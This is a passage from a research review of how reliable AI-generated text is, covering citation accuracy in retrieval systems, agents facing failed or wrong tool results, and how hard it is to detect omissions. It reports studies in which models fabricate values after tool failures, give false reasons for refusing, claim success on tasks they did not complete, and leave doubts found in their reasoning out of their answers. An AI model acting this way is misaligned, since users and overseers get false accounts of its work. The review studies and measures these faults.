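More searching made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to combine accurately. If so, a developer who widens the search to improve coverage may also get more unsupported claims.

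Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tried to find where such errors arise in three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several agents search, take notes and write a long report. They sampled sentences from each agent and checked the content and citations against what that agent had received. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements.

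About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated with the main agent, which assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers then told the agent not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes, which raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%. Separate stages therefore still help developers trace errors, as they did in rule-based systems, but the tracing is less certain because it relies on a language model. The model's labels matched human ones for 76% of the 50 sentences people checked.

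### Remembered answers with citations attached

A citation that supports its sentence doesn't show that the model used the cited passage, because the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then cited a passage that agrees with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by editing the passages. For example, if the passages and the model's answer both gave a certain year, software replaced that year throughout the passages with a false one and reran the question. The model must have used the passages if it now gave the false year, and was relying on what it learned in training if it repeated the original one.

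Six small open models gave 1.2% to 15.7% of their answers from memory (parametric knowledge) rather than from the retrieved passages. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share was 1.2% for the smallest and 13.3% for the largest, at 14 billion parameters. The four largest models overall attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers taken from the passages.

These rates depend on how the passages were edited. The first version of the test left the original year in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rate. The final rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off seems fairly sensible. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the year from the passage, added the year it remembered and objected that the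 source looked wrong, which is probably the best response for most readers.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard automatic check of whether the passages supported each answer. It was no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That reasoning applies to ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result. After the edits, none of the passages contained the remembered year, so a better checker should have detected the mismatch.

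In ordinary use, the retrieved passage and the model's memory usually agree, and when they do, comparing the answer with the passage can't show which of them the model used. This makes little difference to a reader who only wants to confirm a fact, but it matters when a document changes, because a model that answers from memory may give last year's leave allowance and cite this year's handbook.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed which document a model cited without changing its answer. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it cited an article about Heath Ledger. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Citations switched in this way for 9–15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions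 about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but it is weaker evidence about where the original answer came from.

Both experiments used small models from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. The largest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested rarely had this problem, but they did not have to find the facts in long passages. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models did worse at extracting answers from documents the researchers had altered than from the real ones, and the drop was statistically significant for six. Parametric knowledge therefore still seems to interfere with reading, at least in some models.

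### Why the older lessons weaken

SumTime-Mousam's developers could write rules for selecting content because they had a fixed set of measurements, a known group of customers and one table of data for each forecast, none of which a general-purpose RAG system has.

An answer's omissions are hard to identify without a fixed set of facts to compare it with. After months of work, government attorneys missed at least 135 provisions in a narrow area of law. For a question such as "What are the risks of this merger?", nobody may have listed the risks, and two experts would probably list different ones.

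The reader's purpose also varies by question. When the researchers asked STARA how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, it cited a rule that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The rule is still in the state's legal code, so the answer was faithful. It would suit someone studying the law's history, but someone who has just lost a job needs the current rule. The question didn't specify whether expired rules counted. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more generally that a real citation is not enough in law, because a source's authority depends on factors such as the date, the jurisdiction and the source's status.

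A question can also contain a mistake, a problem that programs given only data did not face. Das and colleagues give the example of a user asking how European data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but a search will still return passages about assessments, and the model may write an answer that accepts the mistake. On 26 questions of this kind from a legal expert, GPT-5 with a keyword search made at least one unsupported claim in 31% of its answers, compared with 16% for general questions about the same law. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

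Finally, documents can disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for a conclusion that is stronger than the cited documents justify as a whole. In its example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. Human ratings in a cited paper supported this, but a table in the same paper favoured the other method on a different test. A check for any supporting passage would accept the claim, because the report's fault was leaving out the conflicting result.

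To measure smoothing, they had one agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A language model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. It rated about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 as materially overstated, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. Human readers might be more lenient, since an agent looking for objections will often find some. But some of the overstatement occurs because models don't read their sources in full. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing.

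## Agents whose tools fail or return bad results

When a rule-based generator has no value for a field, it does what its programmer specified, well or badly. In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper, published an automated report on a high school soccer game. Its opening line had `WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT` and `LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT` in double brackets where the teams' mascots belonged, as WGBH's *High schoolers can do what AI can't* (2023) recounts. These look like template fields that the software left unfilled because it had no mascot names. LedeAI's software produced the report from game data that the public had sent in, according to TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback*. The placeholders looked bad but misled nobody, like the "undefined" in SymGen's texts. One more rule could have dropped the mascot whenever its name was missing.

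A language model has no such rule unless someone gives it one. It has to infer that something is missing and then decide what to write. It would probably have handled the mascots better, because the sentence reads well without them. The decision is harder when the missing item is what the user asked for. Agents are tool-backed systems in which the model chooses its own series of tool calls. They often face this problem because tools time out, return nothing or return the wrong thing.

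### A balance the tool never returned

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model writes when a tool returns nothing usable. They prepared 1,024 requests about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as those of a bank, a warehouse and a medical laboratory. Each request asked for an exact value that the model could get only from the tool. Software forced the model to call the tool and always returned one of eight failures. Two of these had the status "error", while the other six had the status "ok" but no usable value.

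Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns `#Zx!!`. Another language model sorted the possible responses into four groups:

- an honest report says that the account service returned an unreadable value;
- an unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances, which is exactly what the tool provides;
- a hedged response gives a value but warns that it may be wrong;
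- a fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether an invented $4,182.30 or `#Zx!!` itself.

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all responses to failed calls

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, on the 688 requests that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose. With a neutral prompt, 10.2% of responses were dishonest. With a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the rate was 14.1%. It reached 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, although that test used a simpler procedure and a different set of requests. The type of failure made a much larger difference, as these results for the second prompt show:

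| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

With 86 responses per row, the model was dishonest in none of the 172 cases where the tool declared its failure and in 97 of the 516 where it did not. The two highest rates are for failures that left other text in place of the value. Telling a user that the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, so some of these responses would have misled nobody. The rate counts them the same as invented balances, which are much worse.

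Sethi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having software turn undeclared failures into declared ones before the model receives them. For a bank balance, this could be a few lines of code:

```python
def read_balance(reply):
    value = (reply.get("data") or {}).get("value")
    if not isinstance(value, (int, float)):
        return {"status": "error", "reason": "no usable balance"}
    return {"status": "ok", "balance": value}
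```

This function catches a redacted, corrupted or missing balance, because none of these is a number. It would accept last month's balance, so it also needs a rule about dates.

### A rule for missing data

Sethi and colleagues tested adding a three-sentence instruction to the prompt. The model had to begin every response with a line reading either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. It had to write FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, such as when it returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% (97 responses) to 0.9% (6 responses).

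When other instructions told the model to verify the tool's result but did not name a failure state, the rate was 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the version. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needed something it was allowed to write in place of an answer. This is plausible and fits Usman's finding that a model invented a value every time it had to fill in a field it had no data for. But the instruction that named a failure state also gave examples that closely match the failures in the test, and those examples may have helped as much as the named state. Sethi and colleagues also checked the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

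Either way, the instruction gives the model what a rule-based generator would have had in its code, a condition that defines missing data and a fixed output for that case. It is weaker than code because the model still judges whether the condition applies. When Sethi and colleagues added the instruction to CrewAI's prompt, the dishonest rate on half of the systems fell from 28.3% but was still 6.1%.

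The status line could let ordinary software do part of the checking by holding back any response that lacks the line. At least 99.7% of responses marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of those without a status line contained a fabrication. It is unclear how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a good result, because every tool result in this test was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED and reported the failure would have scored perfectly.

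A general request for honesty seems to help less. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small open models tasks that they could not complete as required, for example because a file would not open. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B reported success in 73.6% of runs. When asked to report failures and limitations, it still reported success in 33.1%.

### The total of half the rows

A table that has lost half its rows may look complete, whereas a redacted balance shows that something is missing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and made a tool fail in nine different ways. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

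When tools returned partial data like this, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The true rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, the fault had nothing to remove or change in the result. When a file's permissions blocked access, only 15.3% of runs ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent admitted that the data was unavailable. These faults affected different tasks, but a test that placed them at the same point in the same tasks gave a similar result. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, and an explicit refusal of access led to them in 16.0%.

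Kaynar and colleagues also told the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but on partial data the rate rose from 38.3% to about 40%. The instruction could not help an agent that had not noticed the missing rows. Software that checked answers against the tools' output did not help either. It could recalculate the total, but only from the same half of the rows, which did add up to $32,000.

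A count of the expected rows would have exposed the fault. A tool could return "rows 1 to 20 of 40", and software could wait to calculate a total until all 40 had arrived. Some tools already report such counts, but someone has to write the rule that compares them with the number of rows received.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

A tool can also return a complete result that is wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models:

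- For a web search, a language model rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer. Asked about Germany's chancellor, an agent would find pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had left office.
- For a sub-agent, which is a second model that summarises documents for the first, the summary contained a false central claim.
- For a tool that runs code, software multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. This at most doubled or halved the number, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

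The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeated the false content in its answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only for questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These larger models adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

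A high adoption rate is not always a fault. People give models a search tool partly to correct outdated knowledge, and an agent that finds several pages naming Scholz has some reason to believe them. Its answer is also faithful to those pages, and Kochelka and colleagues counted much the same behaviour as a success when models repeated false dates from their input. The arithmetic results are harder to defend, because GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool but gave the tool's wrong number for 60.2% of those it could usually solve.

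Under either standard, an agent with reason to doubt a result should tell the user, but the agents rarely did. Qwen3-30B-Think, whose written reasoning is fully available, gave the code tool's wrong number in 355 runs. Its final reasoning referred to a conflict in 312 of those runs and included the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 answers included a warning. Some of the conflicts may have been minor, since the label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, but that doesn't explain why the correct value appeared in the reasoning and a different one in the answer.

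Across all the models, 4.2% of answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning. The figure was 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of its search answers.

Six models adopted wrong calculations in 40.2% of cases when the code tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

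None of the remedies had a large effect. Telling the six models to check conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent, without noticeably harming accuracy when the tools worked. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption in search further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%, and extra training helped little.

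The test may understate the value of checking, because software altered later search results in the same way as the first ones. Another search would have seemed to confirm the false answer. The code tool's fault was easier to detect, because an agent that asked it to print the number 1 would have received something else.

### From the simulation to the answer

A developer of a rule-based generator can find an error by reading the output of each stage. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found a way to do this for agents that use PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. PHREEQC gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Zhang and colleagues could therefore rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had run while answering 158 multiple-choice questions. For each attempt at a question with a numeric answer, they asked:

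1. Did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
2. If so, did that value appear in anything the agent received?
3. If so, did the agent choose it?

A "no" at the first step means the agent set up the wrong simulation. A "no" at the second means it did not look in the right place, and at the third, that it misused a value it already had.

In one question, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of water after acid was added. The simulation's report gave 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 had also requested a separate output file, which gave the same result as 2.75065. It read only this file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, so it failed at the third step. A number check with a 1% tolerance would have accepted this answer, since all four options were between 2.745 and 2.751.

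Many agent systems save long tool outputs to a file instead of pasting them into the model's input. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, giving the agent a table of contents for the saved report. These are the results for GPT-5.2, where each step's percentage covers only the attempts that passed the step before:

| How the agent got the report | Produced the value | Received it | Chose it | Accuracy on all questions |
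|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into its input | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Saved to a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| Saved, with a reminder to round correctly | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Saved, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

Multiplying the success rates of the three steps shows that the agent produced, received and chose the correct value in about 60% of attempts with the pasted report and 47% with the saved one. Accuracy is higher because it also counts lucky guesses and questions without numeric answers. Most of the loss came after the simulation. GPT-5.2 didn't open the saved report in 60% of attempts, and usually read its own output file. Telling it which file to use helped, but reminding it about rounding didn't.

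To confirm this, the researchers stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's attempts just after a successful simulation, then continued each one three times with the report pasted and three times with it saved. GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the pasted report and 243 of 393 with the saved one. The simulation was the same in both conditions, so it could not have caused the difference.

Final accuracy can hide such a problem. GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with both methods. When the report was in a file, its simulations produced the correct value more often (80.0% against 73.7%), but it then chose that value less often (89.0% against 99.0%). With the instruction to answer from the report, its accuracy rose to 81.6%.

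This kind of tracing needs questions with known answers and a tool that gives repeatable results, so it suits testing better than everyday use. It also shows that GPT-5.2's largest source of error was failing to run any simulation that produced the correct value, which happened in over a third of attempts. PHREEQC was working properly, but the agent had given it the wrong problem, so even an exact report of its output would be a wrong answer. Some of the problems were hard to set up even for a person. An experienced PHREEQC user answered 60 of 75 questions correctly and gave no answer to 13 because the simulation matched none of the options.

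### Checking the tool as well as the text

Rule-based programs can also be faithful to a bad input. In June 2017, researchers were correcting the recorded location of a 1925 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California. Software at the US Geological Survey (USGS) treated the correction as a new earthquake and sent an alert, which Quakebot, a program at the *Los Angeles Times*, automatically turned into a story. The newspaper quickly retracted it, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. Checking the story against the alert would not have revealed the error, but checking the alert against the USGS website would have, because the earthquake never appeared there.

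Agents' tools can also fail without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with plausible but mistaken requests. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, which was up to 691 times too large.

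If a database ignores one of a query's conditions, the count alone doesn't show the error, but extra queries can reveal it. Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 50 of them from women. An agent asks for liver samples from women, but the database ignores the second condition and returns 120 instead of 50. Software can then ask for liver samples that are not from women. If the database ignores that condition too, it returns 120 again. The two counts should add up to 120, the total number of liver samples, but they add up to 240, so something is wrong.

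Dip and colleagues tried several ways of using this check with seven open models, on a test catalogue with faults built in:

| Method | Wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| No check, but permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
| Check, with a warning to the model | 70.1% |
| Check, with a warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
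| Check, with software withholding the count | 1.7% |

Allowing models to report a failure made almost no difference unless they also had evidence of one. The named failure state worked for Sethi and colleagues largely because a redacted or corrupted balance shows that something is wrong. Here the model received a plausible count, so it also needed the result of a check. Even with a warning, most models gave the count anyway unless the prompt allowed another answer. Warnings worked better on GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing its wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but withholding the count eliminated them.

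Withholding counts did not reduce accuracy when the catalogue worked. When it was faulty, the models mostly said that they could not determine the count, and they answered correctly in only 2.4% of cases, down from 16.4% with no check. Catching the mistake before the request runs is better, when possible. On nine real databases, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Software that rejected any filter the database did not list cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent could correct the name and try again.

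The count check also misses faults that affect every query in the same way. If a database treats "liver" as matching "liverwort", both counts and their total will include the liverworts, and the two counts will still add up to the total. The agent can then report a wrong number faithfully, and neither the check on the text nor the check on the tool will catch the error.

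## Finding what a text leaves out

Software can check a database count against a second count, but most texts come with no record of how many facts they should contain. To find an omission, a reviewer usually has to think of the missing fact first. An experiment from August 2026 measured how hard this is for language models, which now do much of the checking of other models' texts.

### Two words missing from an answer key

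Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys for 240 vocabulary questions. Each question gave a meaning and an example sentence, and asked for every English word with that meaning. The correct keys came from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms, and contained three to eight words. The models reviewed each key in three versions:

- the correct key;
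- the correct key with two wrong words added, such as an antonym;
- the correct key with two of its words removed.

The reviewer caught a wrong word by listing it for removal and a missing word by listing it for addition. The correct keys showed how often it proposed unnecessary changes.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words caught | Removals per correct key | Additions per correct key |
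|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models proposed additions, but rarely the right ones. The largest found more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to keys that were already correct. Some of those additions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the 5.46 figure probably overstates its mistakes. The results for wrong words also look slightly better than they should, because the 7-billion-parameter model proposed removing about two valid words from every correct key.

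GPT-5.1, the strongest reviewer tested, caught 86% of the wrong words and 57% of the missing ones. Chen and colleagues also gave it 114 keys based on simple rules, such as "contains a double letter", along with the 15 words to which each rule applied. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones. Doubts about what counts as a synonym can't explain this second gap, because the model only had to scan a short list.

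GPT-5.1 also proposed additions to 54% of the correct keys in the rule-based test and 84% in the vocabulary test. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the catch rates. For missing words, this leaves 9 percentage points in the rule-based test, which is not clearly different from zero, and −27 in the vocabulary test. The subtraction seems too harsh, because adding any word to a correct key counts as a false alarm, while catching an omission requires naming one particular word. Naming 57% of the missing words, with all of English to choose from, is much better than guessing. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.1 found omissions harder to catch than wrong entries, but not that it couldn't catch them.

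### Why judging is easier than listing

A model judges a given word by answering one yes-or-no question, but to list all the acceptable words it must generate candidates, decide on each, and stop at the right point. Chen and colleagues compared the two tasks on the 15-word lists, with the models' reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 93% when it judged the words one at a time and 67% when it listed the ones that fit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% and 88%. Both models had the rule and all the candidates, so the difference came mostly from having to produce the whole list at once.

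With reasoning turned on, the scores for listing rose to 98% and 96%, probably because the models could work through the candidates before answering. Three small Qwen models scored at least 98% when they wrote the rule as a short program that software then applied to the list. Much of the difficulty therefore disappears when there is a clear rule and a finite list, but many open-ended questions have neither.

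Even a reviewer with perfect judgment can miss what a text leaves out. Suppose an answer key for words meaning "begin" contains only "start" and "commence", when the full key has five words. The reviewer will approve both words, but it won't notice that the key is incomplete unless it happens to think of a missing word, such as "launch". If the reviewer is told that there should be five words, it will know that three are missing, though not which three.

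As a result, repeated review tends to remove wrong entries but leave the gaps. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that writes school tests. A commercial grader attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and only 33 to wrong answers in it. The ratio is rough, because when they reran the grader, it confirmed only 25% of its failing verdicts on such questions.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

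An answer key is much simpler than a report. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran a similar test on notes from medical consultations. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, now produce many such notes. The researchers checked a set of notes against the transcripts and corrected them, then made 293 versions with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

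A language model judge scored the faulty and original versions of each note separately. The researchers counted how often the faulty version scored lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge setups, the result was 79–94% for added or altered content and 50–63% for omissions. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy, the judge flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

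Dividing the task helped, while rewording the prompt and taking votes from several runs didn't help much. The model listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note, which turned an open question about what was missing into a series of yes-or-no questions. Run as a series of separate calls, this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that described the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

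Most omissions still went undetected, and both methods did badly when the note mentioned the removed fact again elsewhere. The eight judges also ran without reasoning, to keep costs realistic. A Gemini model that always reasons flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the complete ones, without listing the facts first, so newer judges may do better. (Fox's company uses a judge of this kind itself.)

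Without a list to check against, different judge models may also give different answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked several small models to find harmful omissions in medical advice, and the average number reported varied by model.

The evidence is mixed on whether people have more trouble with omissions than with other errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that clinicians are less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the other errors, so doctors may miss most errors of either kind.

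### Where the list comes from

The simplest list of required facts is the input itself. Each field in the data is a slot, and the usual measure is:

slot error rate = (slots missing from the text + slots wrong or added) / all slots in the input

If a database gives a restaurant's name, cuisine, price range and area, the sentence "Luigi's serves cheap Italian food" omits the area, one of four slots, so its error rate is 25%. Calculating this rate requires only the data and a way to recognise each value in the text. The measure suits tasks like WebNLG, where every fact belongs in the text, but it combines omissions and additions in one number.

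Checking every field produces many false alarms when a text is meant to be selective. *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) checked short descriptions of the weather in Galicia, Spain, in this way. Each input table described the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night. The software counted an omission whenever a kind of weather in the table did not appear by name in the text, and it found at least one in 160 of 272 texts.

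A meteorologist reviewed a random selection of these omissions and judged many of them acceptable. In one case the data included "high clouds" and the text said that open skies would prevail, and the meteorologist considered the text correct. In others, the meteorologist preferred the shorter text to one that listed everything. The software also flagged 46 additions, and the meteorologist accepted 12 of them, including a mention of hail on a day with showers across the whole region. So a list of everything in the data was a poor guide to what the reader needed.

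The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses human summaries to list the facts a text should include. Several people summarise the same source, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. Suppose there are four summaries. All four mention fact A, three mention B and one mentions C, so the average is two facts per summary. The best text with two facts would contain A and B, for 4 + 3 = 7 points. A text with A and C gets 4 + 1 = 5 points, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A text with only A scores 4/7, or 57%.

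The method needs several people to write about every source, and it gives little weight to an important fact that only one of them noticed. Using a single human text as the list takes less work but is riskier. When Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some of these omissions were probably reasonable choices by the clinician, but checking a model's text against such a note won't detect that the model left out the same facts.

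Nugget scoring starts from a question instead. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, uses it for RAG. People or language models read relevant documents and write down the short facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain. They label each nugget as vital or acceptable, and one common score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer states. The coverage calculation for RAG depends on a list of required facts, and the nuggets provide one. A fact missing from all the documents they read can't become a nugget, so the list may have some of the same gaps as the answer.

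### Weighting omissions by harm

All these measures can treat a trivial omission as equal to a dangerous one, although Pyramid weights and vital nuggets help. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weight each omission by how much it could affect a diagnosis. Their method applies to the part of a clinical note that records the patient's history. A language model (GPT-4 in their tests) does each step:

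1. It lists the facts in the conversation and finds those missing from the text.
2. It draws up a list of up to ten possible diagnoses.
3. It grades each fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
4. It groups facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. Each fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.

The penalty for a missing fact is its grade or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger, and the text's total penalty is the sum of these. For example, pain and swelling in the same joint are both signs of inflammation, so each has a uniqueness score of 1/2. If the only sign of a listeria infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, that fact has a uniqueness score of 1, even if listeria is unlikely.

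Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on its importance. However, they saw the model's importance grade before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. The method can also underrate a fact if the model doesn't generate the diagnosis that makes it important. In one conversation, the patient mentioned a trip to the mountains in Vermont, which got a penalty of 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

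### One text, two reviewers

The patient who went to Vermont was a 49-year-old woman with heart failure who had come in for fatigue and dizziness. GPT-4's text about her left out five facts from the conversation. Suppose two reviewers check this text, one trying to find the cause of her fatigue and the other managing her heart failure.

| Fact from the conversation | In the text? | Needed to explain the fatigue | Needed to manage the heart failure |
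|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue for the past few months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No blood in her stools | Yes | Yes | |
| No heavy menstrual bleeding | Yes | Yes | |
| Low haemoglobin | No | Yes | |
| Some swelling in her legs | Yes | | Yes |
| Trouble limiting salt | Yes | | Yes |
| Slightly reduced heart function | No | | Yes |
| No breathlessness or trouble lying flat | No | | Yes |

The reviewer looking into the fatigue finds one of four required facts missing, an omission rate of 25%. The reviewer managing the heart failure finds two of five missing, or 40%.

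MED-OMIT's penalties reverse the order. It gave the low haemoglobin 1 point, the reduced heart function 0.5 and the breathlessness when lying flat 0.1. The text therefore gets a penalty of 1 on the fatigue reviewer's list and 0.6 on the heart failure reviewer's. But the heart failure reviewer would probably not accept 0.1 for the breathlessness, because it is a standard sign of worsening heart failure.

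### What AI scribes leave out

Studies of AI scribes have used several methods to find omissions, and the method affects the result. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They compared the notes with lists of key facts drawn up by two clinical experts for each visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors at a Californian health system review drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. A larger study by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences.

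| Study | Unit | Omissions | False or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, commercial scribes | Key facts on the experts' lists | 13–19% | 1–2% |
| Anderson and colleagues, free scribe | Key facts on the experts' lists | 34% | 7% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with at least one | 18% | 11.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Annotated sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |

The percentages can't be compared between studies, because a note has many sentences and many facts. In all three, omissions were more common than false or invented content, but the margin was much wider in Anderson and colleagues' study. This may be partly because they used a list of required facts, which is better for finding what is missing than what a scribe has made up. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study had no list. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included,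 so each doctor applied a personal standard from memory.

The doctors rated hallucinations as serious more often than omissions. On a scale of 0 to 5 for potential harm, they gave a 4 or 5 to 9 of the 41 notes with hallucinations and 7 of the 64 with omissions. The numbers are small, but they suggest that error counts alone exaggerate how much worse omissions are than hallucinations overall. Some omissions are still dangerous. Of the 13 errors that Anderson and colleagues considered potentially severe or fatal, 9 involved omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

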